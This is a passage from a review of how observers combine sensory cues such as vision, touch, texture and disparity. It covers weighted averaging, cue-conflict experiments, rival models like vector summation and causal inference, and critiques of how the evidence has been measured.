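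The thresholds from Ernst and Banks's experiment can be used to check this reply. Dividing them by √2 gives standard deviations of about 1.6 mm for vision without added noise and 3.3 mm for touch. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 3.3²), or about 3.7 mm. Even if the bar's seen and felt heights were equal, the two estimates would differ by more than 3 mm about 40 percent of the time and by more than 6 mm about 10 percent of the time. With the most visual noise, they would differ by more than 6 mm almost half the time.

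So a 3 mm conflict is well within ordinary error. A 6 mm conflict is less clearly within it when vision is good, because noise adds to the conflict and the total disagreement on a trial can be considerably more than 6 mm. But when Ernst and Banks questioned the observers afterwards, none had noticed any conflict. This is reassuring, although people might combine cues differently without being aware of a conflict.

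Another reply is to compare conflicts of different sizes. If observers use the same weights throughout, each extra centimetre of conflict should change the perceived depth by the same amount. In an experiment that Landy and colleagues describe, observers compared the depth of simulated cylinders that rocked back and forth. One observer saw cylinders whose motion always indicated a depth of 6.6 cm, while their texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. Perceived depth rose in a straight line, by about 0.46 cm for each extra centimetre of depth in the texture. The observer therefore gave texture the same weight whether the cues nearly agreed or differed by a third.

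There is no obvious reason for the line to bend between the smallest conflict and no conflict at all, since noise makes the estimates disagree even in consistent displays, and the visual system would have little cause to change its method. A bend is more plausible where the conflict is larger than noise would normally produce.

### Testing the model without conflict

The model also predicts that people will judge more precisely with two cues than with one, because the reliabilities should add. This prediction applies when the cues agree, so an experimenter can test it without creating a conflict. The table shows what an observer with the noise levels from the first example (2 mm for vision and 4 mm for touch) would do with different weights.

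| Weight of vision | Average judgement, bar seen and felt at 55 mm | Average judgement, bar seen at 55 mm and felt at 59 mm | Standard deviation of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55.0 mm | 56.6 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0.7 | 55.0 mm | 56.2 mm | 1.84 mm |
| 0.8 | 55.0 mm | 55.8 mm | 1.79 mm |
| 0.9 | 55.0 mm | 55.4 mm | 1.84 mm |
| 1.0 | 55.0 mm | 55.0 mm | 2.00 mm |

An observer who gave vision a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 would be only about 3 percent less precise than one who used the ideal weight of 0.8. Few experiments could detect that difference. Precision is therefore good evidence that people combine the cues, but poor evidence of the exact weights. To measure the weights, the experimenter still needs a conflict, which moves the average judgement by 0.4 mm for each step in the table.

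Ernst and Banks pooled trials with and without conflict to calculate the thresholds for both senses together, so their result is not a pure test of this kind. Chang, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Optimized but Not Maximized Cue Integration for 3D Visual Perception*, ran such a test with two macaques. The monkeys saw a flat patch of dots that sloped away from them in one of eight directions, and looked towards one of eight targets to report which side was nearest. The patch was slanted at one of four angles, from 15 to 60 degrees, and shown at distances from 37 to 137 cm.

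On some trials only disparity indicated the slope. On others the experimenters showed the patch to one eye, so the monkey had to rely on perspective, the changes in the size, shape and spacing of the dots. On the rest, both cues were present and agreed. Chang and colleagues' measure of precision works like reliability, so the values for the separate cues should roughly add up to the value for both. One monkey averaged 3.63 with disparity and 3.34 with perspective, a sum of 6.97, and 6.19 with both. The other averaged 2.87 with disparity and 3.59 with perspective, a sum of 6.46, and 7.03 with both.

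The more detailed predictions also did well. Disparity became less useful as the patch moved away from the distance at which the monkey was looking, and perspective became more useful as the slant increased. Across 56 combinations of slant and distance, the predicted and measured precision with both cues correlated at 0.93.

The disparity-only trials may have contained a conflict that the experimenters hadn't intended, because the dots were round, as they would look on a surface that faced the monkey squarely. If their roundness had interfered with disparity, adding more dots should have reduced precision. Chang and colleagues tried between 5 and 250 dots and found that precision rose at first and never fell significantly.

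The monkeys had trained extensively for rewards, so they may have learned to combine the cues better than they otherwise would. Whether their performance was optimal also depends on how one counts cues. The monkeys performed as well as an ideal observer that had disparity and a single perspective cue. But each eye gets its own perspective view, and Chang and colleagues calculated that treating the two views as independent sources would have made the monkeys about twice as precise.

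In people, the precision gained by combining cues depends on how reliable the cues are and on whether they seem to belong to the same object. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found nearly ideal precision when the seen and felt objects were in the same place, but worse precision when they were apart.

### Slant from texture and disparity

Texture and disparity provide a demanding test of the model because their reliabilities change with the surface. A circle on a surface that faces you squarely looks round. Turning the surface by 10 degrees makes the circle's image about 1.5 percent narrower, which is hard to see, but turning it from 60 to 70 degrees makes the image about 32 percent narrower. The same change in slant is therefore much easier to see in the texture of a steeply slanted surface.

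Knill and Saunders point out that people judge slant from texture about ten times more accurately at high slants than at low ones. An observer who follows the weighted-average model should therefore rely more on texture as slant increases, and their observers did. Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) also varied viewing distance, which affects how reliable disparity is. In both experiments, the researchers first measured how precisely people judged slant from each cue alone, then used those measurements to predict the weights.

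Measuring disparity alone is difficult because the two eyes need some pattern to compare, and any pattern has a texture. Both groups used sparse random dots, whose texture is a very poor guide to slant. Knill and Saunders checked this by showing the dots to only one eye, and found that people could only guess which surface slanted more.

Errors can also arise after the observer has combined the cues, for instance when deciding which button to press, and this decision noise would distort the predictions. Suppose two cues have standard deviations of 2 and 4, which give ideal weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If decision noise adds a standard deviation of 3 to every judgement, the single-cue variances will appear as 13 and 25 instead of 4 and 16. The experimenter would predict a weight of 25/38, or about 0.66, for the better cue, and might wrongly conclude that an ideal observer was relying on it too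 much. Both groups concluded that decision noise was too small to matter in their experiments.

Other experiments have found that people do not combine cues in the statistically best way. In *Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination*, Rosas, Wagemans and colleagues (2005) report that people gave more weight to the more reliable cue but did not combine texture and touch optimally. In a thesis, Adams had people judge the depth of spheres in virtual reality, where they could touch real objects in the same positions. None of five models of cue combination predicted the results well.

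Such results count against the claim that people always combine cues optimally. They are less of a problem for perturbation analysis, which assumes that the percept is a weighted average but not that the weights are optimal. If people give texture too little weight, a small conflict should reveal that too. The problem would be more serious if the percept were not a weighted average, because the measured "weight" would not describe how the observer combined the cues.

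### Do people keep the separate estimates?

An observer who combines cues may lose information about each one. If an observer gives vision a weight of 0.8 and touch a weight of 0.2, a bar that looks 54 mm tall and feels 59 mm tall produces a combined estimate of 55 mm, the same as a bar that both looks and feels 55 mm tall. An observer who kept only the combined estimate could not tell these bars apart, even if they could have done so by touch alone.

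Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining sensory information*, found that people lost information about the individual cues when they combined two visual cues, disparity and texture, but kept it when they combined vision and touch. This difference makes sense outside the laboratory, where disparity and texture at one place in an image almost always come from the same surface, but you can easily look at one object while touching another.

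The finding strengthens the case for small conflicts between visual cues. If people can't perceive the separate slants, they are unlikely to notice the conflict and adopt a special strategy for it. With vision and touch, they could in principle compare the two heights and decide which to trust, so it matters more that Ernst and Banks kept their conflicts small and asked observers whether they had noticed any.

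Burge, Hillis and colleagues later qualified the result for vision in *Disparity and Texture Gradients are Combined in Two Ways*. They asked people to pick the odd surface out of three, either by slant or by any difference they could see. They concluded that people can use two combinations of disparity and texture, each suited to a different judgement, but cannot use either cue alone. If so, a weight measured for slant may not apply when people judge another property of the same surface.

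### Outside the normal range

Landy and colleagues, who developed perturbation analysis, did not defend every cue-conflict experiment. As a warning, they used the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint. When two adults of similar height stand in its far corners, one looks far taller than the other, because the perspective cues outweigh the observer's knowledge that adults are usually about the same size.

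Other researchers had used large conflicts like this one to rank cues, on the theory that the highest-ranking cue determines what people see. Landy and colleagues replied that a visual system that normally averages its cues would produce the same results if it discounted a cue that disagreed too strongly. A large conflict can therefore make one cue seem to determine perception alone, even if both contribute in ordinary scenes.

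They asked researchers to interpret such cases cautiously, not to stop studying them. Experiments with distorted or impoverished cues measure real human performance, but in conditions where "it would be unreasonable to expect that visual performance is optimized". To measure cue weights, they recommended realistic displays with several cues that nearly agree.

How closely the cues must agree depends on the display. In some of Johnston, Cumming and Landy's experiments with disparity and motion, the weights changed as the conflict grew, but in others they did not. Landy's group also found cases with texture and motion in which the weights stayed the same. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a size of conflict that is safe in one display will be safe in another.

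## The case against cue-conflict measurements

Landy and colleagues warned against large conflicts but defended small ones. Other critics object to conflicts of any size. They question whether observers have separate cues to weigh, whether vision averages them, and whether people see the depth they report. Some accept the measurements but think they prove much less than researchers have claimed.

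### Do the senses ever conflict?

Stoffregen and Bardy (2001), in *On specification and the senses*, start from Gibson's view that the light, sound and other energy around an animal contain enough information for accurate perception. In their terms, a pattern of energy specifies a situation when no other situation could have produced it, so an animal that detects the pattern does not need to infer anything.

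Researchers usually ask whether one form of energy, such as light, specifies a situation. Stoffregen and Bardy argue that no single form can specify motion, and that only relations across several forms can. They call these relations the global array. They compare this to hearing with two ears. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and the delay indicates the sound's direction. The delay is a relation between what reaches each ear, and it would be odd to treat the two arrival times as conflicting evidence about when the sound occurred. Stoffregen and Bardy suggest that different senses may work together in the same way.

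On this view, the "conflict" in Ernst and Banks's experiment is the experimenter's description. A bar that looks 55 mm tall and feels 59 mm tall produces one pattern across light and touch. A mirror with two robotic devices can produce that pattern, but ordinary bars never do. The conflict appears only when someone splits the pattern into a visual part and a tactile part and compares each with what an ordinary bar would produce. The measured weights might then reflect how people respond to an unusual apparatus rather than how they perceive bars.

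In *We are better off without perfect perception*, Brenner and Smeets replied that people do make conflicting judgements, because the nervous system saves time by processing different properties separately. People take about 200 milliseconds to react when a target they are trying to hit changes speed, but only 110 when it changes position. They also overlook some conflicts that could have given them useful information. So even if the global array distinguishes the apparatus from an ordinary bar, people may not detect the difference. None of Ernst and Banks's observers reported noticing a difference.

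Other commentators doubted that only the global array specifies the world. Gregory Burton asked how many senses it must include, since blind people perceive their surroundings without sight and humans manage without the electric sense of some fish. Ahrens (2001), in *Physiological convergence of sensory signals as a prelude to perception*, pointed to strong evidence that sensory signals converge inside the head. Amazeen and van Orden (2004), in *Specificity in a global array is only one possibility*, found no compelling empirical basis for the claim. Kreegipuu (2001) welcomed the idea that people use patterns across senses but called it superfluous to claim that only these patterns specify the world.

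An experimenter can report the result without using the word "conflict", by saying that judged height rises by 0.2 mm for each millimetre added to the felt height alone. That figure might not apply to ordinary bars, but a critic would need evidence that people respond differently when the seen and felt heights differ. In the texture and motion experiment that Landy and colleagues describe, the weights did not change as the conflict grew.

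### Do depth cues add instead of averaging?

Fulvio Domini and his colleagues accept that vision has separate depth cues but deny that it averages them. In their theory, the depth that each cue signals is proportional to the true depth but usually wrong. The constant of proportionality is the cue's strength, k. Clear polka dots make texture a strong cue, and disparity gets weaker with distance. Vision combines the signals as if they were the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and perceived depth is the length of the long side. For a surface of depth z, with texture (T) and disparity (D):

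perceived depth = √((k<sub>T</sub>z)² + (k<sub>D</sub>z)²)

Suppose a ridge is 10 mm deep, texture has a strength of 0.9 and disparity has a strength of 1.2. The ridge will look 9 mm deep from texture alone and 12 mm from disparity alone. With both cues it will look √(81 + 144) = 15 mm deep, whereas an average would fall between 9 and 12 mm. Domini and his colleagues think this rule keeps vision sensitive to real differences in depth while reducing the effect of irrelevant changes, such as in lighting or surface pattern.

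The vector-sum model also explains why people judge more precisely with two cues, without assuming that either cue is noisy. In this model, the noise comes from the task, such as having to remember one surface while looking at the next. Suppose people need a difference of 3 mm in perceived depth to tell two surfaces apart. The required difference in real depth is 3/0.9 = 3.3 mm with texture, 3/1.2 = 2.5 mm with disparity and 3/1.5 = 2 mm with both. The weighted-average model also predicts exactly 2 mm with both cues, given the thresholds for texture and disparity alone.

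Small conflicts hardly help to separate the models. If texture signals a depth of 10 mm and disparity 11 mm, the vector-sum model predicts that the surface will match a cue-consistent surface 10.65 mm deep, and the weighted-average model predicts 10.64 mm. An experimenter would therefore measure almost the same weight whichever model is right. The weight would describe how much each cue influences the match, but it would not show that vision keeps track of the cues' reliability.

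Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2023), in *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues*, therefore measured how deep surfaces looked instead of asking people to compare two surfaces. Eleven observers, including the three researchers, saw corrugated surfaces between 2.5 and 15 mm deep at distances of 40 and 80 cm. They adjusted a flat wavy line until the height of its waves matched the depth they saw. Surfaces with both texture and disparity cues consistently looked deeper than surfaces with only one. The vector-sum model predicted the combined strength from the single-cue strengths with no adjustable parameters. A line relating the measured strengths to the predicted ones had a slope of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect, though the correlation across observers and distances was only 0.79.

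Averaging also predicts that people's settings vary less when both cues are present, but the settings did not vary less. This is weaker evidence, because translating depth into the size of a flat wave is difficult, and noise from that step could hide a small improvement. When eight of the observers compared pairs of surfaces instead, their thresholds were lower with both cues, and the two models predicted those thresholds about equally well.

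Advocates of averaging have an explanation for the extra depth. A screen is flat, and cues to its flatness, such as uniform blur, may remain in the display. Suppose texture and disparity each signal 10 mm, the screen signals 0 mm, and all three are equally reliable. With one depth cue, the average is 10/2 = 5 mm. With both, it is 20/3 = 6.7 mm, because the second cue reduces the influence of the screen. This would also explain why cues that produced less depth in Kemp and colleagues' first experiment tended to have higher thresholds in the second, since the screen should have more influence when the other cue is less reliable.

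Kemp and colleagues tested this reply by adding stronger signs of flatness. Seven observers viewed a textured surface with one eye or both. With both eyes open, disparity clearly signals that the picture is flat, so averaging predicts that observers will see much less depth. The researchers found no significant loss of depth, and the data favoured a model with no effect by about five to one. Seven other people judged depth from disparity in displays with either tiny dots or large dots whose round shape signalled a flat surface. The data again favoured no effect, but only by a little over two to one, which Kemp and colleagues call anecdotal evidence.

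They have therefore answered the reply fairly well for flat disparity but not for flat texture. Flatness also cannot explain why people overestimated depth in five of the first experiment's six conditions, because it should only reduce perceived depth. But people may simply have set the wavy line too large in every condition.

The reports may also have depended on context. On average, observers reported more depth in textured surfaces in the third experiment than in the first. Kemp and colleagues suggest that observers in the first experiment may have reported less depth from texture because they were also seeing surfaces with disparity. If so, some of the apparent gain from adding disparity came from how people used the wavy line rather than from what they saw.

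### Do people see the depth they report?

In *Minimal theory of 3D vision*, Linton (2023) thinks that researchers often mistake the depth people report for depth they see. He argues that only disparity makes us see depth, while perspective, shading and motion help us understand what we see. If you hold up a photograph printed on a transparent sheet, you recognise which objects are nearer, but they all appear to lie on the sheet. He compares this to reading, where we understand words automatically, but someone who cannot read sees the same marks on the page.

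An observer who judges the slant of a textured patch might report the slant that the picture depicts. A texture weight of 40 percent would then measure how much texture influences the observer's judgement rather than the visible slant. Linton fears that the field will end up with a theory of picture perception instead of the theory of real-world depth perception it wants.

Linton also criticises the common practice of showing two surfaces one after the other, which makes observers compare a surface with a memory. In everyday life we usually see objects side by side. He proposes placing bars with disparity beside a textured surface, to mark out a plane that faces the observer, and checking whether the surface still looks slanted. He made such a display and saw no slant.

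Linton cites earlier experiments in which people's reports seem inconsistent. In one, observers judged that an object seen with one eye, with only motion to indicate depth, was 15 percent deeper than one with both motion and disparity. Closing one eye while watching the second object should then have made it look deeper, but all the observers reported much less depth. In another, observers judged that an expanding object and a point with changing disparity had moved similar distances in depth, 15.2 and 16.4 cm, but they still saw a considerable gap in depth between the two.

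Landy and colleagues argued that closing one eye does not make the world look flat. Linton answers that people can be wrong about their own visual experience. Many believe, for example, that they see sharply across the whole visual field. But this answer also weakens his own evidence, which relies on what people say they see in his display and when they close one eye. An advocate of averaging could add that the bars make it easier to see that the textured surface has no slant in disparity. Disparity should then have more weight, so averaging would also predict less slant.

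The hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face, is another difficulty for Linton because shading seems to override disparity. Linton replies that when he places an object inside the mask, it appears in front of the nose and behind the ears, where it really is, although the illusion seems to persist. He thinks this shows that viewers still see the true depth. A more direct test would replace an object that only looks solid in a picture with one defined by disparity, and ask whether people notice any change in depth. Linton says nobody has done this.

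His argument about pictures matters most for experiments on visual depth. It has little force against Helbig and Ernst's work on shape, for example, because their participants looked at and touched real objects.

### Different rules, similar results

An observer who doesn't average the cues can still produce the results that averaging predicts. The table compares three rules for an observer whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2 mm from vision and 4 mm from touch.

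| Rule | Average judgement, bar seen at 55 mm and felt at 59 mm | Standard deviation, bar seen and felt at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Average the senses, with a weight of 0.8 for vision | 55.8 mm | 1.79 mm |
| Always use vision | 55.0 mm | 2.00 mm |
| Use vision on 80 percent of trials and touch on the rest | 55.8 mm | 2.53 mm |

The average judgement in a cue conflict cannot show that people combine cues, because someone who switches between the senses gives the same average as someone who combines them. Measuring how precise the judgements are can detect switching, but it barely distinguishes averaging the cues from always using vision.

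Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, simulated observers who always averaged optimally to estimate how often real experiments could tell such rules apart. He tested whether the observers' precision differed significantly from what the better cue alone would give. With four observers, about 150 trials for each measured curve and one cue twice as noisy as the other, the test detected the difference only about 25 percent of the time. This design is typical of published experiments and follows published advice. Switching between cues was much easier to rule out, except with the fewest trials.

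Conflicts help to rule out that an observer relies on the better cue alone, because averaging the cues moves the judgement towards the other one. In Scarfe's simulations, a 6 mm conflict usually revealed this shift if one cue was no more than twice as noisy as the other, but a 3 mm conflict was much less effective. Small conflicts are therefore the least useful for comparing models, even though they are the least likely to disturb normal processing.

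Ernst and Banks's experiment gives stronger evidence for averaging than either of its measures would alone. Observers' matches fell between the seen and felt heights, which counts against their using only the better sense, and their thresholds count against switching between the senses. But Scarfe points out that the thresholds could clearly distinguish averaging from using the better sense at only one of the four noise levels, and that Ernst and Banks reported no statistical test of this difference.

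Researchers have also supported averaging by showing that its predictions correlate with their data. Scarfe found that this is a poor test. When he simulated observers who averaged and observers who used the better cue, each model's predictions often correlated about as well with the other model's data as with its own. The two distributions of R², the share of variance explained, overlapped by more than half in nearly every condition, and almost completely with four observers. R² can also be high when the predictions are wrong. If a model predicts weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the measured weights are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, R² is 1.

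Scarfe identifies another error in experiments that measure one cue while a second stays constant. Suppose touch is twice as noisy as vision, and an observer who averages optimally judges a change in seen height while felt height stays the same. The constant felt height makes the change seem smaller, which raises the threshold. When felt height changes and seen height stays the same, the threshold rises more because vision has more weight. Scarfe shows that the measured ratio of the two noise levels is the cube of the true one, so here it would be 8 instead of 2. The experimenter would then predict a weight of 0.98 for vision instead of 0.8. Ernst and Banks avoided this error by testing each sense without the other.

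Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, compared fourteen ways people might use two cues. He found that a 25 percent gain in sensitivity from a second cue was consistent with seven of them. To distinguish an observer who uses one cue from one who makes a separate decision about each cue and then combines the decisions, an experimenter would need at least 400 trials, or seven observers with 50 trials each. The optimal rule also depends on where the noise arises. If it arises after the cues have been combined, the best rule gives both cues equal weight, however reliable each seems when tested alone.

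Jones still recommends measuring weights, because weights and precision together rule out more models than precision alone. Experimenters can use a fixed conflict between the cues, or they can vary each cue randomly and independently and see which one people's answers follow more closely. With the second method, the average conflict is zero, so observers may be less likely to decide that one cue is misleading and change their strategy. To detect switching between cues, Jones suggests asking people to point to the location of a conflicting flash and beep. Over many trials, someone who switches will point to two separate places, while someone who combines the cues will point somewhere in between.

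### How good is the evidence for optimal combination?

Even the basic finding that two cues improve precision can come from a faulty comparison. Suppose Ann's judgements have a standard deviation of 1 mm with vision and 3 mm with touch, and Ben's have 3 mm with vision and 1 mm with touch. When both senses are available, each person uses only their better one, so each has a standard deviation of 1 mm. The group averages are 2 mm for vision, 2 mm for touch and 1 mm for both. Combining the senses seems to have improved precision, although neither person combined them.

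Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, found that 80 percent of the 45 studies they examined made this kind of comparison. In their simulations, it could produce a false finding of combination in up to 100 percent of experiments. Comparing each person's performance with their own best cue kept the rate of false findings below 5 percent. The error is most serious when the better cue differs from person to person, so it does not invalidate every study that made the comparison.

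Derek Arnold and colleagues made the correct comparison in a 2019 study and concluded that people combined information across the senses suboptimally. Rosas and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for texture and touch. Scarfe suggests that researchers should spend less effort trying to prove that people combine cues optimally and more on finding out what affects how they combine them. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison gave similar advice in a 2018 review of suboptimal perceptual decisions.

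Scarfe, Horwood and Riddell (2026), in *Testing models of sensory cue integration with physiological measurements*, have since analysed existing recordings of how people's eyes turned inward and focused on targets between 33 cm and 2 m away. The cues were disparity, blur and the size of the target's image. Responses to the separate cues predicted responses to the combined cues well, more clearly for turning than for focusing. Nobody had to report a depth, so errors in using a response scale cannot explain this result. But a good prediction does not establish optimal averaging unless the rival models predict something different.

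## Does the size of a conflict change how cues are combined?

Landy and colleagues recommended small conflicts because they expected the visual system to process large ones differently. Experimenters therefore need to know how a cue's influence changes as the conflict grows, and whether it already changes enough at small conflicts to distort their measurements.

### The influence curve

Landy and colleagues proposed testing this by moving one cue away from the others in steps and plotting how far the percept shifts. Statisticians call such a plot an influence curve. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to three depth cues, two of which signal 10 cm. If the third signals 13 cm, the average is 11 cm, so a discrepancy of 3 cm shifts the estimate by 1 cm. If the third signals 40 cm, the average is 20 cm, so a discrepancy of 30 cm shifts it by 10 cm. For plain averaging, the influence curve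 is a straight line.

This is a poor rule if a cue sometimes goes badly wrong, for example because the visual system has matched the wrong points in the two eyes' images. A cue whose estimate is 30 cm from the others is probably mistaken. Statisticians handle such cases with robust methods like the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme observations before averaging. When errors follow a bell curve, the trimmed mean is slightly less precise than the ordinary mean, and Landy and colleagues compare this loss to an insurance premium. The influence curve of a robust rule starts as a straight line, bends once the discrepancy exceeds what normal scenes produce, and then falls back towards zero.

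The curve does not show which cue to discount. With three cues, an observer can discount the one that disagrees with the other two, but most conflict displays contain only two. If texture and disparity differ by 30 degrees, the difference alone does not show which is wrong. Later models address this problem using assumptions about what usually causes such a disagreement.

### One source or two?

When a sound and a light seem to come from different places, the usual reason is that they do. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model of an observer who takes this possibility into account. The observer senses a light at position x<sub>V</sub> and a sound at position x<sub>A</sub>, in degrees from straight ahead. Noise with standard deviations σ<sub>V</sub> and σ<sub>A</sub> affects the two senses. The observer expects sources to cluster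 around straight ahead with a standard deviation of σ<sub>P</sub>, and expects a simultaneous light and sound to share a source with probability p. By Bayes' rule:

P(one source) = pL<sub>1</sub> / (pL<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p)L<sub>2</sub>)

Here L<sub>1</sub> is the probability density of the two sensed positions if there is one source, and L<sub>2</sub> is the density if there are two:

- L<sub>1</sub> = exp(−[(x<sub>V</sub> − x<sub>A</sub>)²σ<sub>P</sub>² + x<sub>V</sub>²σ<sub>A</sub>² + x<sub>A</sub>²σ<sub>V</sub>²] / (2D)) / (2π√D), where D = σ<sub>V</sub>²σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>V</sub>²σ<sub>P</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>²σ<sub>P</sub>²
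- L<sub>2</sub> = exp(−x<sub>V</sub>² / (2(σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>²)) − x<sub>A</sub>² / (2(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>²))) / (2π√((σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>²)(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>²)))

The observer then estimates where the sound would be in each case and averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its case. If there is one source, the estimate is a reliability-weighted average of the light, the sound and the expectation that sources lie ahead. If there are two, the light is left out of that average.

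Körding and colleagues fitted the model to people's responses and obtained average values of σ<sub>V</sub> = 2.14°, σ<sub>A</sub> = 9.2°, σ<sub>P</sub> = 12.3° and p = 0.28. Suppose an observer with these values senses the sound straight ahead, at 0°, and the light 5° to the right. Then L<sub>1</sub> is about 0.00109 and L<sub>2</sub> about 0.00077, so the probability of one source is 0.36. If the observer instead senses the light 20° to the right, L<sub>1</sub> falls to about 0.000045 and L<sub>2</sub> to 0.00023, and the probability falls to 0.07. The table adds two more separations.

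| Sensed position of light | Probability of one source | Position of sound, if certainly one source | Final estimate of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.36 | 4.6° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 0.27 | 9.2° | 2.5° |
| 20° | 0.07 | 18.4° | 1.3° |
| 30° | 0.005 | 27.7° | 0.1° |

The last column rises and then falls, as a robust influence curve should. This requires no separate rule for rejecting outliers, because a light far from the sound is less likely to have produced it.

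In the same example, a 5° conflict shifts the sound by 33 percent of the distance to the light. This share approaches 36 percent as the separation shrinks towards zero, so a 5° conflict gives nearly the right figure for signals that agree. A 20° conflict would seriously underestimate it, at only 7 percent. But even 36 percent is far below the 92 percent that would apply if the observer were certain that both signals came from one source. Even a correct measurement of the light's influence is therefore not a measure of relative reliability alone, because the influence also depends on how strongly the observer believes that the signals belong together.

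If this model applies to Ernst and Banks's experiment, the observers must have believed strongly that what they saw and felt was one object, because the measured weights of vision and touch were close to those predicted from reliability alone. They saw and felt a bar in one place, so they had little reason to suspect two objects.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on nineteen people who looked at a screen while wearing headphones. On most trials, a striped patch flashed for 35 milliseconds together with an equally short burst of noise. Each could come from any of five positions, 5° apart, and participants pressed keys to report where they saw the flash and where they heard the noise. The flash influenced the reported position of the noise less when the two were farther apart. With four adjustable values, the model explained 97 percent of the variance in 250 response frequencies.

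Scarfe's simulations showed that a high share of explained variance is weak evidence on its own, so the comparison with rival models matters more. Körding and colleagues compared how probable each model made the data, on a logarithmic scale. A model that always combined the signals did worse than causal inference by 311 units, and one that never combined them did worse by 25. Two other models, which favoured nearby positions without inferring causes, did worse by 18 and 22. The model that never combined the signals came so close because these people seldom treated the flash and noise as one event, as the low value of p indicates. The data are therefore very strong evidence against compulsory averaging and weaker evidence against the other rivals.

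According to *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, the change from combining cues to keeping them separate is gradual, with partial combination at intermediate separations. There is therefore no natural boundary between a "small" and a "large" conflict.

Körding and colleagues also explain a strange result in another group's data. Participants pointed to where a sound seemed to come from and said whether it had the same source as a light. When they reported two sources, they tended to point too far away from the light. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5° to the right. Because hearing is noisy, the sound sometimes seems to come from near the light, and people then report one source. The trials on which they report two sources are mostly those on which noise shifted the sound's perceived position to the left. Sorting the trials by this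 answer therefore produces an apparent repulsion even if the light has no such effect on where the sound is heard. Experimenters who discard trials on which observers noticed a conflict risk a similar bias.

### Which cue gives way?

Texture and disparity usually come from a single surface, so the possibility of two sources is less useful for explaining conflicts between them. Knill (2007), in *Robust cue integration*, suggests that such conflicts usually arise from a false assumption about the object. When we see an ellipse, for instance, we tend to assume it is a slanted circle. If it is really an oval, its shape indicates the wrong slant.

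Suppose an oval is 90 percent as tall as it is wide and lies on a surface that slopes back by 35 degrees. Its image has the same proportions as the image of a circle sloping back by about 42 degrees, because 0.9 × cos 35° ≈ cos 42.5°. Disparity still indicates 35 degrees, so the conflict is about 7 degrees. If the oval is only 70 percent as tall as it is wide, its image matches that of a circle at 55 degrees, and the conflict is 20 degrees.

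Knill modelled an observer who believes that 90 percent of ellipses are circles and that the rest have random proportions. The observer relies on the circle interpretation when disparity roughly agrees with it, which makes shape a precise cue to slant. A strong conflict means that the ellipse is probably one of the random ones, whose shape provides little information about slant. The weight the observer gives shape therefore falls smoothly as the conflict grows, until it reaches the low value suited to random ellipses. In two experiments on the slant of flat figures, people's weights followed this pattern, and the weight they gave shape fell but never reached zero.

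Under this model, shape should lose influence when the two cues conflict, even if it is normally the more precise cue, because it depends on an assumption that may be false. Disparity does not depend on the object in the same way. The model also limits the case for using small conflicts, because even in the smallest one, the possibility that the figure is not a circle slightly reduces the weight of shape. The experimenter measures this reduced weight, which applies to ordinary seeing only if the observer would have the same doubts about a real object.

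A 2009 experiment by Ahna Girshick and Martin Banks varied the conflict between texture and disparity cues to slant. Rideaux and Welchman (2018) reused the data in *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*. They describe perceived slant as moving away from the more reliable cue and then returning to it as the conflict increased. Precision was higher than with either cue alone when the cues agreed, fell as the conflict grew, and then recovered to the level of the more reliable cue. Simple averaging does not predict the return to the more reliable cue or the fall in precision.

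But the more reliable cue does not always dominate. Goutcher, Murray and Benz (2022), in *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth*, studied a square that moved towards and away from the observer. As a real object approaches, its image grows and its disparity changes. In a test with six people and moderate conflicts, the change in size tended to have more weight than the change in disparity. When the conflict was large, however, people saw the object itself growing or shrinking, instead of the motion that the size change signalled. They had apparently stopped assuming that objects keep a constant size, which weights measured with small conflicts would not have predicted.

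### How do people detect a conflict?

Goutcher and colleagues used that impression of changing size to study when people notice a conflict. Nine people, including the three researchers, saw two moving squares, one after the other. The size and disparity of one square agreed, while the size of the other changed by the wrong amount, at the wrong rate or at the wrong time. The participants chose the square that they thought had physically changed size. To compare the three kinds of conflict, the researchers calculated the real change in size each implied. Timing errors were the easiest to detect and rate errors the hardest.

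A model that estimated the motion from each cue and compared the results performed far better than people, and it was not especially good at detecting timing errors. Goutcher and colleagues therefore simulated a million movements of objects with constant size and recorded how often each change in size occurred with each change in disparity. A model that classified a movement as conflicting when it contained too many rare pairs matched people's performance much better, explaining 78 percent of the variance in their thresholds.

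If this is right, whether a conflict disturbs perception depends both on its size in millimetres or degrees and, as Brunswik might have expected, on how improbable the combination of cues is. The evidence is preliminary, because the model had four adjustable values and the experiment tested only three kinds of conflict. The simulated movements were also calculated from geometry rather than from measurements of natural scenes, with every size and distance in a chosen range treated as equally likely.

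### Conflicts of direction and order

Some cues can conflict over which part of a surface is nearer. Under a cloudy sky, hollows receive less light than ridges, so darker points on a surface tend to be farther away. But a dark patch may just be dark paint. In *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information*, Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues (2023) showed 19 people random-dot stereograms of a bump or a dip. The dots also varied in brightness, and disparity placed the darker ones either farther away or nearer. People adjusted a line to match the depth they saw.

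If people always averaged the cues, increasing the contrast between light and dark dots should have increased perceived depth when the cues agreed and reduced it when they disagreed. Contrast did increase perceived depth when the cues agreed (regression coefficient 18.0), but it had no significant effect when they disagreed (−0.4). The effect of disparity was almost the same in both cases (32.4 and 30.9). People apparently attributed the dark regions to the surface's colour whenever disparity ruled out shadow.

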